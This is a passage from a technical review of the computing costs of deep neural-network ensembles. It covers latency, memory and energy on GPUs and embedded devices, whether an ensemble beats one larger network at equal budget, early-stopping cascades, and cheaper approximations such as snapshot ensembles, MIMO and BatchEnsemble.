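A parallel ensemble is also only as fast as its slowest member, and running times vary. If each network is late on 1% of frames and the delays are independent, at least one of five is late on 4.9% of them. The system could average only the members that have finished, but the estimate would be slightly worse. Because average latency hides these delays, *FALCON* (2026), a paper on hardware for self-driving cars, uses worst-case time as its standard. A car has to recognise a pedestrian before the braking deadline on every frame. Most large networks run on chips called GPUs, and engineers can measure a GPU's response time but can't guarantee an upper limit on it.

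### Memory and spare capacity

A network with 100 million weights at two bytes each takes 200 MB, and five such networks take 1 GB. Running the networks one at a time saves some working memory, because only one of them has intermediate results to store at any moment. All five sets of weights should still stay in memory, because loading them from disk for every frame would usually be too slow.

The software that runs an ensemble can take more memory than the weights. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Multi-Model Inference by Merging DNNs of Different Weights*, ran up to 32 networks of one design on a single GPU. When each network had its own process, PyTorch took 500 MB per process, so 16 processes used half of the card's 16 GB before counting any weights. Running the five networks above this way would add 2.5 GB to their 1 GB of weights.

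Weights also have to travel from memory to the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic, and this can take longer than the arithmetic itself. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calls an operation memory limited if it does too few calculations per byte to keep the chip busy. NVIDIA puts the threshold for its A100 chip at 201 calculations per byte. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes a batch of $N$ examples together, the number of calculations per byte is

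$$\frac{4096\,N}{4096 + 2N}$$

With one example, this is about 1, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Only a batch of 223 or more examples keeps them fully occupied.

Batching saves time because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for every example in the batch. Members of an ensemble have different weights, so five members need five times as much reading. Dropout uses the same network for every pass, so an engineer can put ten copies of an image into one batch and switch off different units for each copy. For the layer described above, ten passes might then take little longer than one. The saving is probably smaller for the convolutional layers common in image networks, which already use each weight at many positions in the image.

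An ensemble can use a GPU's spare capacity, because a small network working on one input rarely uses all of a large GPU. Jeong and colleagues found that running networks one after another took time proportional to their number. Running them at once in separate processes was faster for three of the four designs they tested and slower for the fourth. Merging the matching layers of all the networks into larger operations was faster still, by up to 2.6 times for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and up to 3.6 times for a language model. Each of their networks had a different input, but an ensemble can use the same method. PyTorch's *Model ensembling* tutorial shows how to combine members of one design with a standard function.

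The advantage of merging shrinks as the GPU fills up. With batches of eight inputs, Jeong and colleagues found a case where merging was slower than the simpler methods. A busy server that already batches its requests has little idle capacity, so an ensemble is likely to need close to $M$ times the GPU time of a single model.

Pochelu, Petiton and Conche (2022), in *An efficient and flexible inference system for serving heterogeneous ensembles*, measured throughput on such a heavily loaded system. On four GPUs, one large network classified 539 images a second, and an ensemble of four networks of different designs classified 251. Throughput fell less than fourfold, probably because most of the members were smaller than the single network. Placing one member on each GPU gave only 211 images a second, because the faster members sat idle until the slower ones finished. With twelve members on twelve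 GPUs, a better allocation raised throughput from 136 to 338 images a second. A deep ensemble largely avoids this imbalance because its members share one design.

### What researchers have measured on small devices

*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) reports the most complete recent measurements. The tests used networks that estimate distances from a single camera image, running on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. The table compares one network with an ensemble of ten, for a standard design and a lightweight one. The energy values are approximations calculated from the finding that the nine extra members used 90% of the total energy.

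| | Time per image | Energy per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 design, one network | 27 ms | 0.21 J | 138 MB |
| ResNet-50 design, ensemble of ten | 279 ms | 2.06 J | 1,383 MB |
| FastDepth, one network | 12 ms | 0.07 J | 16 MB |
| FastDepth, ensemble of ten | 124 ms | 0.68 J | 158 MB |

All three measures grew about tenfold, so the ensemble gained nothing from idle capacity on this computer. The larger ensemble could process fewer than four images a second. Extra processors could shorten the response time, but at 30 images a second the ensemble would need about 62 W, compared with 6 W for one network. The researchers had set the whole computer to a 30 W mode, so a small robot may not have enough power for an ensemble, even if extra hardware could run it fast enough.

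FastDepth, a light network, matches the camera example. Running three members in turn would take about 37 ms, which fits within the 40 ms available per frame at 25 frames a second, but five would take about 62 ms.

Dropout with ten passes used almost exactly as much energy as the ten-member ensemble, but it needed almost no extra memory. Its uncertainty estimates were much worse. On indoor videos unlike the training data, dropout had an NLL of 3.87 and an ECE of 0.24, while the ensemble had 1.33 and 0.17. At equal energy, the ensemble was therefore the better choice if the memory was available. (Sudhakar and colleagues' own method, which compares successive views of a scene, was cheaper than either.)

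Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports inference times on ARM processors, which are common in phones and embedded devices. On the faster of two chips, a small digit classifier took 2.55 ms to process a batch of 128 images, and an ensemble of ten took 25.5 ms. Before a compiler optimised the code for that chip, the times were 26.5 ms and 265 ms, so the optimised ensemble was slightly faster than the unoptimised single network. An engineer should therefore check how well the single network's code is optimised before rejecting an ensemble as too slow. Every ensemble time Klein reports is ten times the single network's, to within rounding, so Klein may have calculated the ensemble times rather than measured them.

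### Driving systems and the claim that ensembles are too slow

Driving systems have little time to spare even without an ensemble. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), vehicle cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames a second, which leaves 17 to 33 ms per frame. Laser scanners (LiDAR) deliver 10 to 20 frames a second. In *ADPerf* (2025), the open driving system Autoware took 128 ms on average to detect obstacles and dropped 6.8% of the laser frames. The full camera pipeline in *FALCON* took about 1.3 seconds on a board that used less than 7 W, although the deadline in its tests was 100 ms.

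These systems couldn't run several copies of their detectors one after another on the same hardware. But neither study timed an ensemble, and a car maker could add processors. The detector is only part of the pipeline, so an ensemble need not multiply the time spent preparing images or combining sensor data.

Many statements about the resources ensembles need are based on counts rather than measured times. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) warn that extra latency can be prohibitive in self-driving cars, and rate the computing and memory needs of deep ensembles as "High" without giving times. *DUA-D2C* (2024) puts the latency of a five-member ensemble at five times that of one network, based on the number of operations. That is right if the members run one after another on a fully occupied processor, but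 too high if they run in parallel or share a GPU with spare capacity. The comparisons in *Torch-Uncertainty* and by Tangsali and colleagues also use counts, which measure total work and are a poor guide to how long a user waits.

Timing tests should reproduce the conditions of the real system. *All You Need for Object Detection* recommends processing one input at a time and measuring from the sensor's input to the final output. Testing with large batches understates the time per image for a camera system, because the system can't wait for 128 frames before it responds to the first.

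### Energy

Running ensemble members in parallel shortens response time but doesn't reduce the total computation. In tests of language models, *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) found that using more GPUs gave faster answers but didn't save energy, and sometimes used more.

Energy is also harder to estimate than the factor of $M$ suggests. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that estimates based on a GPU's rated power could be up to 4.1 times too high. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 46 generative models, differences in how fully they used the GPU could change energy use by a factor of three to five. An ensemble that uses otherwise idle capacity on a chip may therefore need less than $M$ times the energy of one network, though the measurements on the Jetson show no such saving.

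The balance between training and use depends on the number of predictions. If training one network takes energy $E_{\text{train}}$, one forward pass takes $E_{\text{pass}}$, and the system makes $N$ predictions before its next retraining, then

$$\text{energy per prediction} = M\left(E_{\text{pass}} + \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{N}\right)$$

*Energy-Aware Ensemble Learning for Coffee Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports that training one network took 0.124 kWh, 17.7 times as much as evaluating the whole ensemble, and concludes that using an ensemble takes minimal energy. That is reasonable for a farmer who photographs a few leaves, but not for a camera that runs all day. The larger network uses roughly 0.2 J per forward pass on the Jetson, so 0.124 kWh is enough for 2.2 million passes. A camera that records 25 frames a second reaches that number in about a day, after which one network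 has used more energy for predictions than for training.

### Where the cost hardly matters

An ensemble's running time matters least when its output isn't needed immediately. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), researchers ran several object detectors of different designs on simulated driving scenes and used their disagreement to find conditions in which perception fails. In one rainy scene, the detectors became sufficiently confident about an obstacle only when it was 11 to 12 metres away. Such a test can run overnight, and the car needs only one of the detectors.

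The extra computation also matters little if each prediction replaces a much longer calculation, such as one of Chavare's 15-minute crash simulations. Tangsali and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which car designs engineers should check with a full simulation. Their ensemble, trained on one body shape, was the best method at recognising estate cars as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.650 for dropout. But it did little better than chance on a shape closer to the training data, and choosing designs by uncertainty reduced the remaining errors only modestly. The five training runs, each on eight GPUs, probably took more computation than the five passes per design.

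Training can also account for most of the computation in active learning, where a model chooses which examples to label or simulate next. The choices are not needed within milliseconds, but the ensemble may need $M$ new training runs in every round. The extra training is still worthwhile if each label requires a laboratory experiment or an hour of a specialist's time, but not if a single network chooses equally well, as Lopez and colleagues found for their patterned materials.

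Some networks are so small that even ten of them need little memory or computing time. In *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025), a ten-network ensemble took up about 1.1 MB and, on a desktop processor, was orders of magnitude faster than the Bayesian calculations it was meant to replace.

Ensembles of larger networks can also be worthwhile when predictions are rare and valuable. Suppose a hospital analyses 200 scans a day with a network that takes one second per scan. Four more networks of the same size, run in turn on the same machine, would add four seconds to each result and about 13 minutes of computing a day.

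## With the same computing budget, does an ensemble beat one larger network?

An ensemble of five networks usually performs better than its members, but it uses five times as much computing as one of them, so it should be compared with one larger network that uses the same amount. For image classifiers, several medium-sized networks are often more accurate than one very large network that uses the same total computing. When the computing budget is small, however, splitting it among several networks usually gives lower accuracy than using it all on one. There is little evidence that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are better than those of a single network with the same accuracy.

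"The same budget" can mean the same number of weights, which determines memory use, or the same number of arithmetic operations per input, which largely determines energy use. Both grow with roughly the square of a network's width. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, and doubling both numbers gives 40,000. A network twice as wide therefore needs about as much memory and arithmetic as an ensemble of four networks of the original width, and a network four times as wide needs about as much as an ensemble of sixteen.

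Averaging $M$ networks divides the variance $V$ between training runs by $M$ but leaves the error $S$ that all runs share. So $M$ small networks have a better expected Brier score than one large network if

$$S_{\text{small}} + \frac{V_{\text{small}}}{M} < S_{\text{large}} + V_{\text{large}}$$

Smaller networks tend to have a larger shared error, and their predictions may also vary more. Splitting the budget among $M$ networks helps only if dividing the variance by $M$ outweighs both effects. In the 2017 ImageNet experiment, an ensemble of five reduced the Brier score from 0.317 to 0.280, so a single network with five times the computing would have needed a score below 0.280 to beat it.

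### Evidence that one larger network does as well

The main evidence against ensembles comes from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, a 2022 paper by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues. They collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies, and added ten CIFAR-10 designs and three ImageNet designs with five training runs each. They built ensembles of four from each set of five runs. They tested the single networks and the ensembles on ordinary photographs and on shifted ones, which were newly collected or artificially corrupted.

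In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks classified 94.26% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and a single wider network classified 94.28% correctly. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection with the same classes, the figures were 86.10% and 86.26%. The Brier scores also matched, at about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

The ensemble and the wider network tended to help on the same photographs. The researchers measured how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 on each photograph. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The correlation was about as high between two ensembles with similar scores, and between two single networks.

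The paper also challenges the idea that disagreement among members makes ensembles especially robust to distribution shift. When networks' errors on shifted photographs are plotted against their errors on ordinary ones, the points fall close to a straight line. If ensembles were unusually robust, they would make fewer errors under shift than the line predicts. The researchers compared 93 single networks with 274 ensembles on ImageNet, and 54 single networks with 380 ensembles on CIFAR-10. The ensembles followed the same lines as the single networks. For ImageNet and a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in error.

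The NLL and the Brier score gave the same result. An ensemble does better under shift than its members, as Ovadia and colleagues found, but only by about as much as its better score on ordinary data predicts. The ECE was a partial exception, because a network's ECE on ordinary photographs did not predict its ECE under shift, and the ensembles had some advantage on this measure on CIFAR-10.1.

The study also tested whether disagreement between members adds information beyond each member's own uncertainty. Members disagree more on shifted photographs, but each member is also less certain there. When the members were equally uncertain on average, they disagreed nearly as much on ordinary photographs as on shifted ones, with a few exceptions under heavy corruption. By contrast, in a small demonstration, a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model whose uncertainty has an exact formula) was more uncertain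 away from its training data even after the same adjustment for average uncertainty.

That is a problem for anyone who interprets disagreement among an ensemble's networks as a sign of missing knowledge. But every shifted photograph in these tests showed one of the classes the networks had learned, so the result may not extend to objects from other classes.

### Why theory predicts a tie, or worse

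Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that, under certain conditions, splitting a network into an ensemble makes almost no difference. They studied random-feature models, which are simplified networks whose first layer consists of random units, called features, that never change. Training adjusts only the last layer. The models are overparameterised, which here means that they have more features than training examples and can fit the training data exactly. Each ensemble member has its own random features, much as each member of a deep ensemble has its own random starting weights.

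The central theorem is that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same prediction, for every input, as one infinitely wide model. The shared error $S$ is therefore the same for models of any size, as long as each has more features than there are training examples. That leaves only the variance. For a model with $D$ features, the variance is roughly $c/D$ for some constant $c$, so

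$$\frac{V_{\text{small}}}{M} \approx \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{c}{D} = \frac{c}{MD} \approx V_{\text{large}}$$

Averaging $M$ models with $D$ features each removes as much variance as putting all $MD$ features in one model, and neither choice wins.

The proof covers regression with a squared-error loss and no penalty on large weights. It assumes that extreme feature values are rare and that the features are varied enough to fit any set of training labels. ReLU, a very common type of unit, violates the second condition, but arbitrarily close approximations to ReLU satisfy it. With a small penalty $\lambda$, the predictions of the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times $\lambda$.

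For an ensemble to match one larger model, each member must also have far more features than there are training examples. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, a model's variance is proportional to $1/(D - N - 1)$, where $D$ is its number of features and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, one model with 800 features has 43% less variance than an ensemble of four models with 200 features each. With 10,000 features per member and 40,000 in the single model, the difference is less than 1%.

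Dern and colleagues also conclude that the variance between members measures how much a prediction would change, on average, if the network became infinitely wide, because the members' average prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model. This variance is proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, and so has a sound Bayesian interpretation, when the features are Gaussian, but not necessarily when they are more realistic. The link between variance and width fits the 2022 finding that ensembles and wider networks improve predictions on the same photographs.

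They also trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Ensembles of three-layer networks had nearly the same error as larger single networks with the same total number of weights. This result is encouraging for the theory, but it comes from a small regression task.

In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved that dividing a fixed total number of features among more models always raises the expected error, if the engineer chooses the best penalty on large weights in each case. The proof treats the features as Gaussian and uses an approximation that is accurate for large models and datasets.

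The harm from splitting a fixed number of features among several models depends on the amount of training data. Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 features among different numbers of models for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Splitting did little harm when each model had many more features than there were training examples. It did much more harm when each model had fewer features than examples, because the model's size then limited what it could learn. Their fitted curve for CIFAR-10 implies that ten times as many features would reduce the error by about 21% if they all went into larger models, but by only 11% if the number and size of the models grew equally.

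Real networks learn their own features, which both theories leave out. Ruben and colleagues note that if deep ensembles do beat single networks of the same total size, likely reasons include this feature learning and poor tuning. In their experiments, ensembles stayed close to the best possible error over a wider range of penalties than a single model did, so an ensemble may be the safer choice for an engineer who can't tune carefully.

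### Experiments where several smaller networks win

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether their ensembles did well on corrupted photographs only because they had more capacity. They doubled the number of filters (the units of a convolutional layer) in their CIFAR-10 networks, both with and without dropout. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. But doubling the filters takes about as much computing as four ensemble members, and the ensemble had ten, so the test doesn't establish how a single network with the ensemble's full budget would have done.

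In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared accuracy at equal numbers of operations. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of eight narrow Wide ResNets reached the same 95% accuracy as one network four times as wide, with just over half the operations. On ImageNet, they used EfficientNet, a family of classifiers numbered by size from B0 to B7. Two B3 networks together were more accurate than one B4 and used fewer operations. The result reversed for the smallest networks, where ensembles of B0 networks were far less efficient than a single B1.

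Kondratyuk and colleagues had trained the EfficientNets without the usual strong image distortions to see the effects of overfitting. That probably hurt the largest networks most. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, later found the same pattern using off-the-shelf networks. Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 while using 20.5 billion operations instead of 37 billion. But ensembles of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, did worse than single networks that needed the same amount of computation.

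Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the inequality above. Averaging reduces the error that comes from variance between training runs, which is a larger share of the error in large networks than in small ones. Most of the error in small networks comes from limited capacity, which averaging can't fix.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) made the most careful comparison at a fixed number of weights, in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*. They trained Wide ResNets and VGG, an older image classifier, at widths from very narrow to almost three times the usual. They tuned the regularisation (the measures against overfitting) separately for each size and corrected the temperature before measuring NLL. Skipping either step could easily have made the comparison unfair to large networks.

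Splitting the budget across multiple networks still gave better results than using one network. For VGG on CIFAR-100, it gave the best NLL at every budget plotted, and the best number of networks was usually much higher than one. The same effect appeared in other settings and for accuracy, including at budgets below the 15.3 million weights of a standard VGG. Running a few medium-sized networks was only moderately slower than running one wide network.

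Larger networks gained less from ensembling in these experiments, and beyond some size, making the members larger worsened the ensemble's NLL. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect that the largest networks were still not regularised enough, although the predictions of wide networks may also differ less from one another. If insufficient regularisation is the cause, better training would reduce the advantage of splitting the budget across several networks.

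An engineer doesn't have to try every split. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the temperature-corrected NLL of an ensemble of $n$ networks closely follows a curve of the form

$$\mathrm{NLL}_n = c + b\,n^{a}$$

where $c$ is the NLL of an unlimited ensemble, $b$ is the most that ensembling can gain, and $a$ is slightly above $-1$. Six trained networks of each size gave enough data to fit the curve on ensembles of one to four and extrapolate. In most cases this identified the best split or the one next to it.

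### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) matched single networks and ensembles by performance, not by computing budget. Dern and colleagues describe the wider network in its direct comparison as four times the width of a ResNet-18. If so, it had roughly 16 times the weights of one ResNet-18, compared with four times for the ensemble. A single network could match the ensemble, but perhaps only with four times the computation. The 2022 paper leaves the choice to practical matters such as the budget, and warns that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

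The studies that favour splitting the budget also don't show that ensembles have a special kind of uncertainty. Kondratyuk and colleagues measured only accuracy, and Lobacheva and colleagues measured accuracy and NLL on ordinary test images. Both results are compatible with the 2022 finding that an ensemble performs under shift as its score on ordinary test data would predict. An ensemble can need less computing than an equally good single network without being more trustworthy.

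The conflict with the random-feature theory is harder to resolve. That theory predicts that an ensemble can at best tie with one larger network, but Lobacheva and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked better, even though they tuned each network size. Feature learning could plausibly explain the difference, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

These experiments also don't cover pretraining a language model, the long first stage in which it learns from a large collection of text. The same trade-off suggests that plentiful text favours one large model, because the model's size then limits what it can learn. An ensemble becomes more attractive when text is scarce and the model has to train on it many times, since a larger model is then more likely to overfit. Both predictions extrapolate from much smaller models, so they deserve only modest confidence.

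### Running further members only when needed

All the comparisons so far assume that every member runs on every input. A cascade avoids this by stopping early on easy inputs:

1. Run the first member.
2. If its confidence reaches a chosen threshold, return its answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the next member and average the predictions so far.
4. Repeat the check until the average is confident enough or no members remain.

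An input that passes through every member gets the full ensemble's answer. Engineers choose the thresholds on held-out data after training, so an existing ensemble needs no retraining.

Suppose a cascade has two members of equal size and 20% of inputs need the second. The average cost is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2 \text{ passes}$$

compared with two for the full ensemble. The slowest inputs still need two. If each pass takes 12 ms, the average is 14.4 ms, but one input in five takes 24 ms. A system with a 20 ms deadline would miss it on all of those inputs, even though the average looks comfortable. Starting both members at once would solve that problem and lose the saving. The cascade also needs as much training as the full ensemble, and normally keeps both members in memory.

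Wang and colleagues built cascades from networks of different sizes, so these were not deep ensembles in the strict sense. One cascade, a B3 followed by three B5s, matched the accuracy of a single B7 on ImageNet with 5.4 times fewer operations on average. The B3 alone handled 67.3% of the photographs, and only 5.5% needed all four networks. On a Google TPU, the average response time for single images fell from 126.6 ms to 23.2 ms. When the TPU processed images in large batches, throughput rose from 81 to 280 images a second.

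A photograph that needs all four networks takes about 32.7 billion operations, nearly five times the cascade's average. That is less than the B7's 37 billion, but a cascade's worst case can take more operations than the single network it replaces. Wang and colleagues therefore also searched for cascades with a limit on the total computation of all members. The table shows their results for matching a B6.

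| | Accuracy | Average operations (billions) | Worst case (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Cascade without a limit | 83.7% | 4.1 | 25.9 |
| Cascade with a limit | 83.7% | 4.2 | 15.0 |

The limit raised the average only slightly and brought the worst case below that of the single network. The last column matters most for a system with strict deadlines, but reports of average speed leave it out.

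A cascade can also use a single network. Wang and colleagues ran a B6 on each photograph at its normal resolution, then again at a higher resolution if its confidence was too low. This method matched a B7 while using 22.8 billion operations on average. It reduced computation much less than the cascade of separate networks did, but it required no additional training.

Cascades work less well when one input requires many separate predictions. In one test, the networks labeled every pixel in images of street scenes. A cascade that decided once per image whether to run the second network used an average of 568 billion operations, compared with 507 billion for the larger network alone. Most images contain something difficult, and the average confidence for a whole image doesn't show where it is. Dividing each image into small squares and deciding for each one reduced the average to 398 billion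 operations per image.

### Cascades for uncertainty

An accuracy cascade runs its later members on every input with low confidence. If the purpose is to decide which inputs to accept and which to refer to a person, much of that computing is unnecessary, because a later member's output matters only if it could change the decision. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore send only inputs near the decision threshold to later members.

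A hospital might use an ensemble of two and refer every scan with an average confidence below 90% to a doctor. If the first member's confidence is below 80%, even a second member with 100% confidence can't raise the average to 90%. The doctor will see the scan either way, so the second member doesn't need to run. If the first member's confidence is 97%, the scan is referred only if the second member gives the same answer less than 83% confidence, which is possible but uncommon if the members usually agree.

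Suppose the first member's confidence is above 97% for 700 of 1,000 scans, between 80% and 97% for 200, and below 80% for 100. A cascade that stops only above 97% sends 300 scans to the second member, for an average of 1.3 passes per scan. Sending only the middle group reduces the average to 1.2 without changing any decision about the 100 scans below 80%.

The reduction in computing applies only to that one decision. Outside the window, the reported probability comes from a single network, so disagreement between members can't be measured. If the hospital later changes its threshold, or wants to rank all its scans by uncertainty, it has to run the second member on more of them.

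Distribution shift can also slow a cascade. If a new scanner lowers the first member's confidence, so that 70% of scans need a second member instead of 20%, the average rises from 1.2 passes per scan to 1.7, and a server sized for the usual load may fall behind. It is worse if the first member is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scan, because the cascade then stops before running another member that might disagree.

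## Can cheaper approximations keep the benefit?

Approximations that need less computing can keep much of a deep ensemble's benefit, but how much varies widely between tasks. Most save resources by making the members share weights or training, and members that share more tend to make the same mistakes. A cascade avoids this problem, but engineers still have to train and store all its members.

The methods save different resources. The table shows approximately how much of each resource a method needs with $M$ members, as a multiple of what one network needs.

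| Method | What the members share | Training | Stored weights | Computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | One training run | 1 | $M$ | $M$ |
| Sub-ensemble | The early layers | 1 to $M$ | 1 to $M$ | 1 to $M$ |
| Early-exit ensemble | Most of one network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIMO | One network, divided among them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BatchEnsemble | One set of weights, which each member rescales | up to $M$ | 1 | $M$ |
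| Distilled network | One network that imitates them all | $M + 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble spread over video frames | Nothing, but they take turns | $M$ | $M$ | 1 |

### Snapshot ensembles

A snapshot ensemble takes all its members from one training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, falls until the network settles into a solution, and the engineer saves a copy of the weights. The learning rate then jumps back up, which pushes the network towards a different solution, and the cycle repeats. The ensemble still needs $M$ sets of weights and $M$ forward passes, so the method saves no memory or time at prediction.

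Each member also gets only a fraction of the training. In *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) took ten snapshots from a run of 200 passes through the data, which leaves 20 passes per member. They compared several ensembles designed to need less computing, using small greyscale pictures of five kinds of industrial part and a network with only 80,865 weights. The last three columns give computing costs as multiples of the single network's.

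| | Accuracy | NLL | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 96.6% | 0.112 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 98.1% | 0.070 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Snapshot ensemble of ten | 94.7% | 0.177 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| MIMO with four members | 96.0% | 0.117 | 1.25 | 1.2 | about 1 |
| BatchEnsemble of ten | 98.8% | 0.050 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The snapshot ensemble did worse than one ordinary network. Its earliest members disagreed strongly with the others, and early snapshots tend to be inaccurate. On unfamiliar parts, its uncertainty rose mostly because individual members were less sure, while disagreement between them increased little. Longer cycles might have helped, since similar methods did well in Ashukha and colleagues' comparison.

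### Sharing the early layers

A sub-ensemble copies only the last part of a network. Engineers first train one complete network, then freeze its early layers (the trunk) and train several new versions of the remaining layers (the heads) on top. For each input the system runs the trunk once and every head once. If the trunk accounts for a share $s$ of the network's operations, the speed-up over a full ensemble is

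$$\frac{M}{s + M(1 - s)}$$

Five separate networks need about 2.8 times as much computation as five members that share a trunk, if the trunk accounts for 80% of each network's computation. Adding members raises this ratio, but never above $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the trunk's share of the computation. The limit is 5 when $s = 0.8$.

*Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 15 times on photographs of house numbers. These are ratios of operation counts, not measured running times. The 15-fold figure came from copying only the final classification layers, and that version barely improved on the NLL of a single network. Versions that copied more layers came close to a full ensemble's NLL with about two to five times fewer operations.

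Sub-ensembles were also worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Five full networks distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.957 for a sub-ensemble with five heads and 0.973 for one with 15. If the trunk discards whatever makes an input unusual, none of the heads can recover it. The trunk's own error also strongly predicted the finished sub-ensemble's error over ten repetitions, so one poor training run of the trunk affects every member.

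A layer ensemble stores $K$ versions of each layer, as a deep ensemble of $K$ networks does, but any version of one layer can feed any version of the next. Three layers with five versions each give $5^3 = 125$ networks. Many of these networks begin with the same layers, so the system can compute the outputs of those layers once and reuse them. Running all 125 networks separately takes 375 layer computations, while reuse cuts this to $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$.

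Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2022), in *Layer Ensembles*, report that reuse made predictions up to 19 times faster than the same layer ensemble without reuse. A layer ensemble with five versions per layer and 20 selected combinations was at least 1.5 times faster than a deep ensemble of 30 networks and used a sixth of the memory. Its uncertainty estimates were also about twice as close to a reference from a Gaussian process. Adding combinations improved the estimates up to 36, after which they got worse. The quality tests all used synthetic regression data, so they are weak evidence about photographs or speech.

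Early-exit ensembles have the best timing results of the methods that share layers. They attach small output layers, called exits, at several depths of one network and average all their predictions, which takes a single forward pass. The exits differ because each uses features from a different depth. Early features are less informative, so the early exits may need a few extra units. A cascade can also use early exits, but it stops at the first confident one instead of averaging them all.

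Campbell, Qendro and colleagues, in *Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles*, tested early-exit ensembles on recordings of heart and brain activity. For detecting epileptic seizures, a deep ensemble of five took 21.4 ms per prediction on an ordinary processor, and an early-exit ensemble of five took 4.2 ms. The early-exit ensemble had an NLL of 0.306 and an ECE of 0.027, against 0.316 and 0.028 for the deep ensemble and 0.432 and 0.081 for a single network. The two ensembles did about equally well, since the differences between them are smaller than the variation between test splits. Results on the other two datasets were similar, but Campbell and colleagues did not test inputs from unknown classes, on which sub-ensembles did poorly.

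### Several members inside one network

Large networks often have capacity to spare. Engineers can remove 70% to 80% of the connections from a trained network without losing accuracy, which suggests that three or four smaller networks could fit inside it. *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) used this spare capacity in a method called MIMO ("multi-input multi-output").

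During training, a MIMO network receives $M$ unrelated images at once, and each of its $M$ output layers learns to classify one of them. Features of the other images don't help with that task, so each output comes to depend on its own set of units. At prediction time, the network receives $M$ copies of the same image, and its $M$ outputs are averaged. Only the first and last layers need to grow. For a large image classifier, the number of weights rose from 36.479 million to 36.492 million, and the operations per pass from 10.559 billion to 10.561 billion.

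The outputs needed different training images to make different predictions. When Havasi and colleagues attached several output layers to a network with one input, the layers made nearly identical predictions. MIMO's members, which received different images during training, disagreed about as much as independently trained networks. When the researchers varied one input at a time, almost every unit responded to only one input.

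Each extra member leaves less capacity for the others, so their accuracy falls as $M$ grows. On ImageNet, the network lacked the capacity for completely separate members, so Havasi and colleagues sometimes gave several members the same training image. This lets members share features but makes them more alike. Thuy and Benoit did this often in their much smaller network, but MIMO was still slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, and its members disagreed less on unfamiliar parts than those of any other ensemble they tested. MIMO probably suits networks that are large for their task, which small devices don't typically run.

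Packed-Ensembles divide the network explicitly. Engineers make every layer $\alpha$ times as wide and split it into $M$ groups with no connections between them, so that each group is a separate member. The wider layer would have $\alpha^2$ times as many weights, and the split divides that by $M$:

$$\text{relative number of weights} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M}$$

Doubling a network's width and splitting it into four groups leaves the number of weights unchanged. This produces four networks of half the original width, which the hardware runs as one large operation. The method is therefore another way to divide a fixed number of weights among several networks, and it probably suits medium-sized networks better than very small ones.

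### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble stores one full set of weights and gives each member a cheap way to alter it. Take a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose weights form the matrix $W$. Member $i$ has two lists of numbers, $r_i$ with one number per input and $s_i$ with one number per output. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The connection from input $a$ to output $b$ thus has the shared weight $W_{ab}$ times the member's own numbers for $a$ and $b$. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of the same list. Training adjusts the shared weights and all the lists together.

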